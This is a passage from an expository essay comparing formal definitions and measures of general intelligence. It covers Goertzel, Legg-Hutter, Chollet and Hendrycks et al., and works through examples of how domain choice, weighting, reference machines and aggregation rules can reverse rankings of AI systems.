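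A version of Υ that uses Kt still doesn't penalize agents for the computation they use, because the formula applies Kt to the environment. If the 100-bit program were an environment, counting its 2²⁰ steps would cut its weight by a factor of about a million for every agent equally. An agent could still spend a century on each move without lowering its score.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe treated the environment's response time and the agent's speed separately. They adapted Kt to count an environment's slowest response, because an examiner can't ask an agent to wait several hours for its next observation. They needed a different method to account for the agent's speed.

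### Charging for the agent's resources

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2010), in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, made the most direct change. He let the evaluator choose the weights of environments and goals, so that a system can specialize in those it is likely to meet, and called the result pragmatic general intelligence. He then divided by the computation used to get *efficient* pragmatic general intelligence. Leaving out the period over which he measures performance, the formula is

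Π(π) = Σ ν(μ) γ(g, μ) η(Q) V(π, μ, g) / Q.

Here ν(μ) is the weight of an environment μ, γ(g, μ) is the weight of a goal g in it, and V is how well the agent achieves that goal. Q is the amount of computation, and η(Q) is the probability that the agent uses that amount on the goal. The sum runs over environments, goals and amounts of computation. This is probably the closest anyone has come to a formula for efficient cross-domain optimization. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) presents Yudkowsky's phrase and Goertzel's wording as two ways of describing general intelligence.

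Dividing by resources causes the same problem in this formula as in Yudkowsky's quotient. Suppose two goals have equal weight, but the easy one takes 1 unit of computation and the hard one takes 1,000. An agent that achieves only the easy goal scores 0.5. Achieving the hard one as well raises its score to only 0.5005, an increase of a tenth of a percent. In *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, Goertzel (2021) treats skill at achieving goals as just one aspect of intelligence and argues that no single number or list of numbers can capture the whole.

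Hernández-Orallo and Dowe limited the agent's time instead of dividing its score by the resources it used. Theirs is an anytime test, meaning the examiner can stop it at any moment and still get a score. Rewards range from −1 to 1, and random behavior averages zero. The test starts with a very simple environment and a short time limit, such as one microsecond. When time runs out, the examiner records the average reward and starts a new environment with a limit 50% longer. The new environment is more complex if the agent did well and simpler if it did badly. The final score is the average over all the environments. Rewards gradually count for less while the agent is idle, so it can't keep a high score by getting lucky once and then doing nothing.

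Speed strongly affects scores in this test. An agent that needs a second for each move can't act in the first 35 environments, which together take less than three seconds, so it scores zero in each. Even if it earned the full reward in every later environment, its average after an hour would be only about a third. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe point out that speed matters less as the test gets longer, but its effect fades slowly because each environment takes longer than the last. They therefore recommend a second test that counts moves instead of seconds. An agent that does badly on the timed test but well on the second is intelligent but slow.

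The timed test counts only time, so the same program will score higher on a faster computer, and an agent loses no points for using a thousand computers at once. It is useful to know how quick a system is, but a quick system may be very wasteful.

Energy would register the thousand computers. Perrier (2025), in *Watts-Per-Intelligence*, replaces Υ with a weighted sum of performance on a finite list of tasks and divides the system's power consumption by it:

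Φ = power in watts / intelligence.

A lower Φ is better. Perrier then derives a minimum for it from Landauer's principle, which states that erasing one bit of information releases a certain minimum of heat, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. If a system's intelligence is at most α times the number of bits it has to erase, then

Φ ≥ cF / (ατ),

where c is Landauer's minimum, F is the factor by which the hardware exceeds it, and τ is the length of the measurement. A system can therefore improve by wasting less energy in its hardware or by getting more intelligence out of each erased bit.

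The physics of erasure is well established, but its link to intelligence is an assumption. Perrier defends it by arguing that planning means merging possible histories and overwriting memories, which a system can't undo without using energy. But reversible computers could in principle do long calculations while erasing very little, and nobody has measured α for any system. In Perrier's example, the same algorithm has a lower Φ on a graphics processor than on an ordinary processor, and a still lower Φ on a chip modeled on neurons. This example also uses assumed values of F, not measured ones.

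Φ is also a quotient. A human brain runs on about 20 watts. If it scored 1 on a list of tasks, a chip that used a millionth of a watt and scored 0.001 would have a Φ 20,000 times as high.

All these measures add a penalty for the agent's use of resources to a framework in which the agent thinks outside its environment. Orseau and Ring observe that even Russell's bounded optimality, which accounts for real hardware, keeps the agent's computation separate from the environment. The alternative is to make the agent part of the world it acts in, so that slow thinking has consequences without a separate penalty. *What The F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) describes one attempt, which treats software, hardware and environment as a single system and defines intelligence as the ability to adapt.

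## What counts as a domain and how much each one weighs

In Yudkowsky's example, bees that build hives and beavers that build dams work in different domains. But the definition of a domain also allows hives and dams to be grouped under construction, since both are structures. It equally allows dam-building to be split into a separate domain for each kind of wood a beaver has to learn to chew.

One reader of *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization* could not see how to characterize domains mathematically and thought that people could define them arbitrarily. Another suggested looking at what it takes to cross from one domain to another. For example, a person who puts a honeycomb structure into a dam has carried over a method from beehives. On this view, two tasks are close if a short set of instructions can turn a method for one into a method for the other.

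That gives distances between tasks but not a number of domains, because someone still has to decide how close two tasks must be to count as one domain. The number also depends on which system does the converting. A bee can't turn hive-building into dam-building, whereas Yudkowsky described the human domain as "not too complicated processes in low-entropy lawful universes", which covers almost everything people do. If each system's own abilities set the boundaries, a person would get credit for one enormous domain, the same number as the bee. The evaluator therefore needs to use the same list of domains for every system.

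A domain's boundaries also determine which actions count. Yudkowsky pointed out that Kasparov could have kicked the computer off the table if the rules had allowed any means of winning. Although Deep Blue was stronger at chess, Kasparov was stronger in the wider domain of stopping the opponent by any means.

### How the count decides the ranking

Suppose system A scores 30 bits in chess and 10 in mathematical proofs, while system B scores 10 in chess and 25 in proofs. A leads 40 bits to 35 in total. Now the evaluator splits proofs into algebra and geometry, and each system gets the same score in both as it did in proofs. B now leads 60 to 50, although neither system has changed. Averaging the scores also reverses the ranking, since A leads 20 to 17.5 before the split and trails 16.7 to 20 after it.

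When all domains are weighted equally, splitting one increases its total weight. A leads when chess has more than three-sevenths of the total weight (about 43%), but splitting proofs into algebra and geometry cut chess's share from a half to a third. The evaluator can prevent the reversal by dividing proofs' original weight between algebra and geometry, which keeps A ahead by 20 to 17.5. But someone who had started with three separate domains would have given each a third and ranked B first.

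Because bits add up over independent tasks, a ranking by total bits doesn't depend on how the evaluator groups the tasks, but it does depend on how many tasks there are. If the proofs domain consisted of one algebra problem and one geometry problem, A would score 20 bits on it and B would score 50, and B would lead by 60 to 50 overall. One more game of chess would put A back in front, by 80 to 70.

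Summing bits also gives enormous weight to domains with large outcome spaces. Printing 10 million alternating bits, the easy task in Toby's example, scores 9,999,999 bits. A few lines of code that did this would score about ten times as high as an engineer who scored 1,000 bits in each of a thousand domains, for a total of one million.

The usual remedy is to normalize by dividing the score in each domain by the most bits anyone could get there, so that every domain runs from 0 to 1. The few lines of code then score 1 in total, and the engineer might score several hundred. However, the maximum depends on how finely the evaluator ranks the best outcomes. Suppose any win at chess is worth 20 bits and nothing is better, so a win scores 1. If the evaluator starts to prefer quick wins, and the quickest is worth 40 bits, the slowest win drops to 0.5. In domains such as car design, nobody knows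 the maximum.

### Dividing before or after adding

The order in which an evaluator divides by resources and adds across domains can also reverse a ranking. Suppose system C gets 20 bits for 1 unit of resources in one domain and 20 bits for 100 units in another, while D gets 20 bits for 5 units in both. If the evaluator divides within each domain and then adds the results, C scores 20.2 and D scores 8. If the evaluator totals the bits and resources before dividing, C has 40 bits for 101 units and D has 40 for 10, so D scores 4 and C scores about 0.4.

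Someone who needs each task done once should add first, because D finishes both with a tenth of the resources. Dividing first makes sense for someone who has 100 units to spend in each domain, on as many separate tasks as they will cover. C would then get 2,000 bits in one domain and 20 in the other, while D would get 400 in each. Goertzel's formula divides before adding, while Perrier's adds up performance on all tasks before comparing it with power consumption, so the two could rank the same two systems in opposite orders.

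Bits beyond blind search depend less on whether the evaluator scores the domains separately or pools them, because taking logarithms shrinks the influence of domains that use very few or very many resources. If trying one candidate takes one unit of resources, D leads by 35.4 to 33.4 with separate scoring and by 36.7 to 33.3 with pooling.

### Equal weights for every problem

Giving every possible problem the same weight looks like the least arbitrary scheme, but Wolpert and Macready's no-free-lunch theorem shows that it makes all search methods equal. Take a finite set of candidates and a finite set of possible scores. A problem f assigns a score to each candidate. A method tests m different candidates one at a time, and can use the scores so far to choose the next. For any two methods a₁ and a₂, and any sequence of scores v,

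Σ P(v | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(v | f, m, a₂),

where both sums run over all possible problems f. Any measure of success that depends only on the scores found therefore has the same average for both methods.

When all problems have equal weight, the scores so far carry no information about the remaining candidates. Suppose there are three candidates, each either good or bad, which makes eight possible problems. If a method tests the first candidate and finds it good, four problems fit that result. The second candidate is good in two of them, and the third is also good in two, so it makes no difference which one the method tests next. The same holds if the first candidate is bad.

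The theorem assumes that methods never test a candidate twice, and it doesn't count the computation they use to choose the next one. Yudkowsky's definition counts that computation, so if all problems had equal weight, blind search without repeats would rank near the top, because it gets the same average result with very little computation. Yudkowsky accepted that no intelligence can optimize in every possible universe, and remarked that the vast majority of them are heat baths at maximum entropy. To say that people are better optimizers than blind search, an evaluator has to give more weight to problems with some structure.

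### Weights by simplicity

Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence gives more weight to simpler environments. But complexity depends on the choice of reference machine, and can differ between machines by up to a constant. A 100-bit difference in complexity hardly matters for a trillion-bit random string, but it changes an environment's weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the choice of reference machine can reverse the ranking of agents. Each version of AIXI scores highest on its own reference machine. But for any version, there is an environment that gives no reward forever if an agent's first action matches AIXI's, and full reward forever if it doesn't. Some reference machine gives this environment 99.9% of the weight. On that machine, this version of AIXI scores at most 0.001, and every agent that starts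 with a different action scores at least 0.999.

They also proved that any agent a computer could run, even one that does nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum if the machine is chosen to suit it. The proof uses an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows a given policy and never gives another reward once it deviates. If only the first m rounds count, some machine gives all agents the same score. With two possible actions, each program on that machine begins with m bits that scramble the agent's m actions. All the scramblings have equal weight, so the expected rewards don't depend on what the agent does.

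A system that only predicts can recover from a bad reference machine, because it makes a limited number of extra mistakes before the data correct it. An agent may never recover, because if its starting assumptions wrongly make an action look disastrous, it won't try the action and so won't discover the error.

These machines are contrived, as Leike and Hutter acknowledge, and the proofs don't show that two everyday programming languages would rank real agents differently. But nobody has defined a natural machine. Markus Müller tried to single one out by how easily machines can simulate each other, and the calculation had no solution. Another idea is to require that the chosen machine and a standard one can simulate each other with short programs. Someone would still have to choose the standard machine, and the requirement doesn't exclude much. One of the bad machines keeps AIXI on a fixed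 policy until its expected reward falls below a thousandth, yet needs only ten extra bits to simulate an ordinary machine.

### The objection to Occam's razor

In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) reject simplicity weights, whichever machine is used to measure simplicity. They welcome Legg and Hutter's idea of judging decisions across a wide range of environments, but they know of no serious basis for believing that simpler environments are more likely. Physics includes both particles and galaxies, and biology includes both molecules and mammals. They also note that a recent defense of Occam's razor in machine learning justifies it as a means to good predictions, without assuming that the truth is simple.

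Their complaint that "simplicity" is vague applies less to Legg and Hutter, who defined it exactly for any given machine, although the choice of machine brings back some of the vagueness. Universal intelligence also doesn't commit anyone to the simplest hypothesis, since it averages over all of them. The lack of a foundation is harder to answer. A partial reply is that only finitely many environments are simpler than any given level, so weights with a finite total must eventually shrink as complexity grows. But this doesn't justify halving the weight for each extra bit of complexity, or show how to weight a game of chess against a proof.

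Decision theory offers a way to avoid weights. Dominitz and Manski start by discarding any action that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. They consider the choice among the remaining actions fundamentally difficult, with no single best method. Applying the discarding rule to whole systems gives Yudkowsky's partial ordering again, with environments in place of resource levels. It leaves A and B unranked because each does better than the other in some domain.

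If the domains include all computable environments, the rule cannot rank any two systems that ever behave differently. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent is worse than another in this sense, because for each agent one can construct an environment that rewards exactly what it does and punishes any other behavior. The rule can therefore identify inferior systems only if someone chooses a restricted list of domains.

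### Weights from the world people live in

One natural restriction is to weight problems by how often they arise, as Goertzel's formula allows, but the frequencies depend on whose problems are counted. Beavers often build dams and never play chess, so a beaver might score higher than Kasparov if problems were weighted by how often beavers face them. Human frequencies also change. A system that could navigate by the stars would have scored high in 1750 and would score low today, without having become any worse at it. Rare problems may also matter more than common ones. Designing a vaccine is better evidence of intelligence than tying shoes, though people do it far less often.

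Commercial testers make a similar choice when they favor the work that customers want done. The testing firm Artificial Analysis combines nine tests in its index of AI models. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking* groups the tests under knowledge work, coding, science and a general category. According to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, the firm replaced knowledge tests that had become too easy with harder ones, including one in which models produce documents, spreadsheets and diagrams. This keeps the index useful to a company choosing between models, but a domain can lose its weight because most systems have mastered it, even if people need it as much as ever.

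### Equal weights for human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes its domains from psychology instead. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists built from more than a century of test results. The theory groups skills using factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for tests on which the same people tend to do well. Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities and gave each 10% of the total.

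| Ability | GPT-4 (2023), points out of 10 | GPT-5 (2025), points out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

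*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that psychological theory fixed the list's domains in advance, so nobody can quietly narrow them after seeing which ones a system is good at. Hendrycks and colleagues made a separate choice of weights for AI.

Those weights depend on how the list divides abilities. Algebra and geometry are parts of mathematics and count for 2% each, while three of the ten domains are kinds of memory. Merging those three into one domain and weighting the resulting eight domains equally would raise GPT-5's score from 57% to about 65%. Also making each of the five parts of mathematics a full domain would raise it to about 76%. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable.

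Hendrycks and colleagues also left out six physical or sensory abilities, such as smell and touch, from an earlier list of 16 broad human abilities, according to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026). They wanted to measure the mind rather than the senses or movement. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) starts from the same psychological theory but gives half the total weight to sensorimotor ability, because its authors consider the body central to human thought. On their scale, a model that can't sense or move can't score above 50%, however well it reasons.

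Grouping abilities by human test results may also suit machines badly. People who do well on one broad ability tend to do well on the others, but GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories. The abilities also affect each other. Hendrycks and colleagues place the ARC-AGI puzzles, a well-known test of abstract reasoning, under on-the-spot reasoning. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the third version of the puzzles with the standard setup, and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. Their grouping would count this as a gain in reasoning, although it came from better access to the model's own earlier work.

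A deeper mismatch with Yudkowsky's definition is that his domains are classes of problems, while storing memories is a means of solving them. If a model with no long-term memory finishes a job by keeping good notes, Yudkowsky would credit the result, since he wanted creative shortcuts to count. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately test for the missing ability because they think such workarounds are brittle and give an illusion of generality.

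The published totals haven't kept up with newer models. In August 2026, the project website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed 27% for GPT-4 and 57% for GPT-5. A month later, after the release of GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that AGI had arrived, without specifying a definition or a test.

### Adding, multiplying or taking the worst

Even with fixed domains and weights, there are several ways to combine the scores. A sum lets a strength in one domain make up for a weakness in another. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system with 90% on speed and nothing on memory storage would collect 9 points toward general intelligence from speed alone. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, addresses this with a family of averages. For n scores s₁ to sₙ, the average is

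Mₚ = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n]^(1/p).

With p = 1 this is the ordinary average, which ranks systems as a sum does. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, the n-th root of the product of the n scores. As p falls toward minus infinity it approaches the lowest score. A smaller p penalizes uneven performance more heavily.

For the chess and proof systems, the rules give these results:

| Rule | Chess and proofs | Chess, algebra and geometry |
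|---|---|---|
| Sum | A 40, B 35 | A 50, B 60 |
| Geometric mean | A 17.3, B 15.8 | A 14.4, B 18.4 |
| Minimum | A 10, B 10 | A 10, B 10 |

The ranking by geometric mean reverses just as the ranking by sum does, but it doesn't depend on the scale used in each domain. Suppose the evaluator expresses scores as multiples of a standard system's score and adds them up. In the original two domains, B wins by 2.8 to 2 if A is the standard, and A wins by 3.4 to 2 if B is the standard. Under the geometric mean, A is about 10% ahead with either standard.

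The geometric mean's weakness is that a single zero score makes it zero, so Fourati replaced zeros with a tiny positive number. This gave a geometric mean of 0% for GPT-4 and 16% for GPT-5, using an earlier set of GPT-5 scores that totaled 58%. The 16% depends on the size of the replacement. It is consistent with replacing zeros with one millionth of full marks, but one thousandth would give about 31%, and no replacement would give 0%. Raising GPT-5's memory storage score from 0% to 30% would add only 3 points to the ordinary average but would lift the geometric mean to more than 50%.

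Fourati's preferred score averages Mₚ over all values of p from −1 to 1, which gives 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5. He supports it by noting that GPT-4 scored about 6% on one hard reasoning test and versions of GPT-5 scored 10% and 18% on another. This is weak support because a test percentage depends on how hard the designers made the questions.

The minimum doesn't change when someone splits a domain into parts with equal scores, so it avoids the problem that reversed the order of A and B. But it is extremely sensitive to which domains are on the list. If the list included multiplying two 30-digit numbers in a second, every human would score zero, the same as a rock. The minimum also doesn't reflect progress outside the weakest domain, so GPT-4 and GPT-5 get the same score because neither can store new memories. A minimum is reasonable for something like a lone astronaut's skills, where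 one gap can be fatal, but much less so for a team whose members can cover for each other.

Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing all ten scores with the total, since a system could score 90% overall and still be unable to remember anything new. The separate scores can also settle a comparison that the total leaves in doubt. GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 in all ten abilities, so no choice of weights could put GPT-4 ahead.

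## Generality as breadth and generality as transfer

Adding up a system's scores over a fixed list of domains measures breadth, meaning how many of those domains it handles well. People who call a system general often mean that it would also do well in domains nobody prepared it for, which is transfer. A system can have a great deal of breadth without any transfer.

Suppose an evaluator publishes a list of 100 test domains. An engineer writes a separate solver for each one and adds a switch that recognizes the domain and passes the problem to the right solver. This bundle scores 0.9 out of 1 in every domain, and so does a learner that learned all 100 by itself. They tie on the sum, the geometric mean and the minimum of their scores. The evaluator then adds 20 domains that neither the engineer nor the learner has seen. The bundle scores zero in the new domains and the learner scores 0.6, so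 across all 120 domains the bundle averages 0.75 and the learner 0.85.

The engineer can then write 20 more solvers, which brings the bundle back to 0.9 and puts it ahead. The ability that transferred to the new domains was the engineer's. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) makes this point about ANALOGY, a 1960s program that solved geometric puzzles like those in IQ tests. Its programmer had worked out the abstract form of the puzzles and coded the solution.

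Counting resources doesn't reliably distinguish the bundle of solvers from the learner either. If each domain's solver takes 1,000 units of work to build, while the learner takes 50,000 to build and 100 more for each domain it learns, the bundle takes less work for up to 55 domains. With 1,000 domains, the bundle takes 1,000,000 units and the learner takes 150,000.

An evaluator could instead judge a system by its algorithm. *People Evaluate Agents Based on the Algorithms That Drive Their Behavior* describes experiments on whether people do this. Participants saw only one example of each agent's behavior, so they had to estimate from its algorithm how well it would do on other inputs. Judging from outside, as Yudkowsky wanted, requires testing the system in domains its builders didn't expect.

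### Measuring breadth apart from strength

An average score mixes how widely a system performs with how well it performs. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) separates the two by taking the difficulty of each problem into account. It defines a fully general system as one that solves every problem up to some level of difficulty, whatever the domain.

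Let ψ(h) be the share of problems of difficulty h that a system solves. Then

capability Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

spread S = √(2 ∫ h ψ(h) dh − Ψ²)

generality Γ = 1/S.

Suppose ten domains each have problems of difficulty 0 to 10. An all-rounder solves everything up to difficulty 5 and nothing harder. A specialist solves everything in five domains and nothing in the others, which is half the problems at each difficulty level. Both have a capability of 5. Generality is the reciprocal of spread, so it is infinite for the all-rounder, whose spread is zero, and 0.2 for the specialist, whose spread is 5. The formula gives the specialist a lower score without using any information about domain boundaries. The score still depends on the mix of problems. If nine-tenths of them came from the specialist's five domains, its generality would rise to 0.33.

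Γ also depends somewhat on capability. A system that solves a random 1% of the problems at every level has a spread of about 1, so it looks five times as general as the specialist. A normalized version corrects for this by comparing a system's spread with the spreads possible at the same capability. It runs from −1, for a system that solves only the hardest problems, to +1, for the all-rounder. The specialist and the 1% system both get 0.

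Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the normalized measure to people, animals and machines. These are some of the results:

| Test | Test-takers | Average generality | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual mazes | 496 people | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Letter series | 48 people, 12 programs | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Object recognition | People, macaques, neural networks | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| Memory for odors | 10 rats | 0.28 | 0.16 |
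| Physical reasoning | 53 orangutans | 0.74 | 0.13 |
| Classifying irises, first difficulty measure | 419 programs | 0.75 | −0.32 |
| Classifying irises, second difficulty measure | 419 programs | 0.84 | 0.11 |

The psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that general intelligence shows up more weakly in more able groups. If that carried over to this measure, more capable systems would be less general, but mostly they weren't. The correlation of 0.92 is less impressive than it looks, because the narrow range of difficulties in the object recognition test may have produced it.

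Two programs built around arithmetic progressions solved some hard letter series but failed easier ones that followed other patterns. They were highly capable but less general than most of the people tested. On a benchmark for simple learning algorithms, however, machines were more general than people of similar capability.

For the irises, the correlation changed sign when the measure of difficulty changed. Under one measure, a flower is hard to classify if the most similar flowers belong to other species. The other measure is the number of conditions a decision tree needs to classify the flower.

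This measure doesn't distinguish the engineer's bundle from the learner. Ten solvers that each handle a different domain up to difficulty 5 are together perfectly general by this measure. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues tested only skills that their subjects already had. They write that measuring the potential to acquire skills would require learning tasks whose difficulty depends on the help available and on what the learner can already do.

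### Chollet's measure

Chollet defines intelligence as a system's "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". He objects to measuring skill alone because developers can raise it without improving this efficiency, by building in knowledge or supplying more training data. For example, OpenAI's program Five beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after 45,000 years' worth of play, using 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Within days of its public release, non-champion players had found ways to beat it reliably.

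He therefore separates the system that learns from the program it produces. In his terms, a training algorithm is an intelligent system, and the finished network that plays one game is a "skill program". The program has skill, but he attributes intelligence to whatever produced it. By this standard the bundle is just a skill program, and the intelligence belongs to the engineer who assembled it.

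The measure uses Kolmogorov complexity. Let K(X) be the length of the shortest program X that reaches the required skill at a task, and K(X | Y) the length of the shortest program that produces X when given Y. Let A₀ be the system before training, and T the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training examples. There are three ingredients:

- Generalization difficulty, GD = K(X | T, A₀) / K(X), is the share of the solution still missing for someone who has both the original system and the simplest answer to the training examples.
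- Priors, P = [K(X) − K(X | A₀)] / K(X), are the share of the solution that the system starts with.
- Experience, E, is the relevant new information in each training step, added up over all the steps and divided by K(X).

Chollet illustrates generalization difficulty with points on a line. A learner sees that −0.75 is labeled false and 0.15 is labeled true. The simplest rule is that positive numbers are true, but this rule mislabels a new point, −0.1, which is also true. A longer program that stores the examples and copies the label of the nearest one labels −0.1 correctly. A learner that keeps only the simplest rule throws away information it may need later.

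The intelligence of a system is then

I = average over tasks of [ω θ Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E)],

where θ is the required level of skill and ω is the value the evaluator places on reaching it. The sum runs over every course of training C that gets the system to that level, and p(C) is the probability of each. A system that succeeds only some of the time therefore scores lower.

Suppose the shortest solution to a task is 1,000 bits long, training always succeeds, and ω and θ are both 1. The scores might be:

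| System | P | E | GD | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| Slow learner, which needs everything twice | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.3 | 0.17 |
| System with most of the answer built in | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |

P and E add up to 1 both for the quick learner and for the system with most of the answer built in. By definition, and luck aside, a system that ends up with the shortest solution must have received all 1,000 bits before or during training. Its denominator can't fall below 1, and it exceeds 1 only if the system needed some information more than once. The total can be lower if the system reaches the required skill with a longer program that doesn't reveal the shortest one. The penalty for built-in knowledge therefore comes mostly from the numerator, where GD can't exceed 1 − P.

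Including A₀ in GD also makes the measure "developer-aware", meaning a situation must be new to the developers as well as to the system. If it is new only to the system, the developers may have built in the answer. New levels of a video game don't meet this requirement when the developers have the program that generates them, since they can train the system on as many levels as they like.

Chollet tried to meet this requirement in his own test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), by keeping 200 of its 1,000 tasks private. Each task shows about three examples of one colored grid turning into another, and the test-taker must apply the same change to a new grid. The tasks assume only knowledge that people may have from birth, such as that objects persist and that small numbers can be added.

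### Two different denominators

Yudkowsky divides optimization power by whatever the system uses up, including time, computation and energy. Chollet's formula divides by relevant information, so a learner that sees three examples and then tests a trillion programs against them gets the same score as one that solves the task immediately. He mentions computation, time, energy and risk only as terms that others might add to the formula.

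Conversely, Yudkowsky would count a million trials that teach a system nothing new, because they use a great deal of time and energy, but those trials add nothing to E. Built-in knowledge that is irrelevant to the task adds almost nothing to P. If a resource is something with competing uses, most information isn't a resource, because a system can apply the same fact to every task it meets.

Informative trials count in both denominators because they take time and add to experience. Priors resemble the earlier design work in Yudkowsky's alternative measure, but the two can differ enormously in size. For example, a ten-digit number contains about 33 bits whether someone looked it up or found it through a year of computation.

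The definitions disagree most about a machine that is built with complete plans for a Dyson sphere and can't learn anything else. Yudkowsky wanted anything that could build a Dyson sphere to score very high. Under Chollet's formula the machine scores near zero, because the task requires no generalization from what it already has. This is consistent with his view that the intelligence belongs to whoever drew up the plans.

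### Objections to learning efficiency

In *On a measure of intelligence*, Gurevich (2024) points out that Chollet's ratios depend heavily on the choice of programming language. In his example, a generalization difficulty of 1/100 becomes 1,000,001/1,000,100, or nearly 1, in a language that adds a million bits to every complexity. He also notes that no computer can even approximate these quantities to within a fixed error.

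The effect on the final score is just as large. Suppose every program must begin with the same million-bit header. The differences that make up P and E stay the same in bits, but GD rises to almost 1. The quick learner's score rises from 0.30 to 1,000.3, and that of the system with most of the answer built in rises from 0.10 to 1,000.1, so the penalty for built-in knowledge practically disappears. An evaluator can avoid this by fixing a sensible language in advance, as Gurevich accepts, and he doesn't think Chollet's approach really depends on the formulas. Chollet presents his definition as a useful guide for research, not as the only correct one.

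Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, objects to defining intelligence as learning efficiency. Research shows that children learn better than adults, so the definition implies that people become less intelligent as they grow up. Chollet's formula lowers adults' scores further because they start with more knowledge. A possible reply is that Chollet connects his definition with fluid intelligence, the psychologists' term for the ability to handle new problems. People can lose some of this ability while gaining acquired skill. But the everyday word "intelligence" covers both, so Chen is right that the definition leaves out part of what people mean by it.

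Chen also objects that AI systems can memorize hundreds of thousands of data points in a short time, which would make them far more intelligent than people. This is a problem for definitions based only on the speed of learning, but Chollet's multiplies by generalization difficulty, which is close to zero for a task that requires only memorizing. Chen takes Chollet's definition to assume unlimited data and computing power. The formula does ignore computing power, but Chollet names unlimited data as one way to fake intelligence.

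Chen's point about learning curves is harder to answer. Suppose Ann reaches 80% on a skill after 10 hours and 95% after 100, while Ben needs 20 hours for 80% but only 40 for 95%. Chollet would compare them at a fixed level of skill, and he admits that the choice of level is subjective. Ann is more intelligent if the level is set at 80%, and Ben is if it's set at 95%. A learning curve is a performance curve with experience as the resource, so crossing curves cause the same problem here as they did for the quick and slow route planners.

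Leslie Valiant, a computer scientist whom Gurevich consulted, asked what real-world phenomenon Chollet's model is supposed to correspond to. Transfer would be a natural answer, but a high score doesn't guarantee wide transfer. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) argues that under this definition, being more intelligent also means being more generally intelligent. Whether that holds depends on the scope, because the formula averages over tasks. If each system is averaged only over the tasks it can learn, one that learns a single task brilliantly beats one that learns a thousand tasks fairly well. When both are scored on the same thousand tasks, the first system gets zero on 999 of them and loses. Chollet requires a shared scope for comparisons, so someone still has to choose the list of domains.

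### One mechanism or many

Whether breadth is evidence of transfer depends partly on how general intelligence works. *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* starts from Yudkowsky's definition and contrasts a compact intelligence with an ensemble. A compact intelligence would use one efficient method for every real-world domain, so getting better at prediction in one domain would help in many others. An ensemble would combine many narrow methods, and progress in one would often not improve the others.

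The essay tentatively concludes that people are closer to an ensemble. Damage to one region of the brain can leave a person able to recognize objects but not faces, and a much rarer condition leaves a person able to recognize faces but not objects. At six months, babies tell monkey faces apart about as well as human ones, but by nine months they are better with human faces. But there is also evidence of flexibility, since in people born blind the visual cortex takes on other work, such as reading braille.

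Chollet's examples suggest that human abilities are narrower than they seem. People are very good at finding the shortest route through a small set of points on a plane. When asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest methods, which is to keep going to the farthest remaining point. He compares intelligence to physical fitness: scores in running, swimming and throwing would probably correlate, but that wouldn't make the human body suited to the surface of Venus. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* similarly notes that *g*, the factor psychologists extract from test results, shows that human abilities correlate, not that humans are intelligent across all domains.

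Intelligence might be compact despite the no-free-lunch theorems, because real problems have structure that a single method might exploit. *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* credits this argument to Yudkowsky in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). The essay guesses that the more structure the world has, the more compact the best intelligence will be. A commenter disagreed, giving the example of a flat plain with a hundred tall spikes, which has plenty of structure but requires a searcher to learn each spike's location separately.

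The same commenter proposed a third possibility, a system that needs special methods but can create them as needed. People seem to work partly like this, since they develop new circuits for chess or the piano. The essay's author replied that this was mostly what they had meant by "ensemble", because a fixed set of methods could never cover all the problems in the world. On this view, getting better at chess does little to improve a person's Go, but getting better at learning would improve both.

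These possibilities have different consequences for adding up scores. Suppose that, across a population of systems, scores in any two domains have a correlation of r and vary equally. The average over n tested domains then has a correlation of

r√n / √(1 + (n − 1)r)

with the score in an untested one. If a single mechanism does most of the work and r is 0.9, ten domains give a correlation of 0.94. A short list is then enough, and the weights hardly matter. If r is 0.5, ten domains give 0.67, and no number of domains can give more than 0.71. For unrelated solvers r is zero, so the total describes only the domains on the list and changes with every choice of weights.

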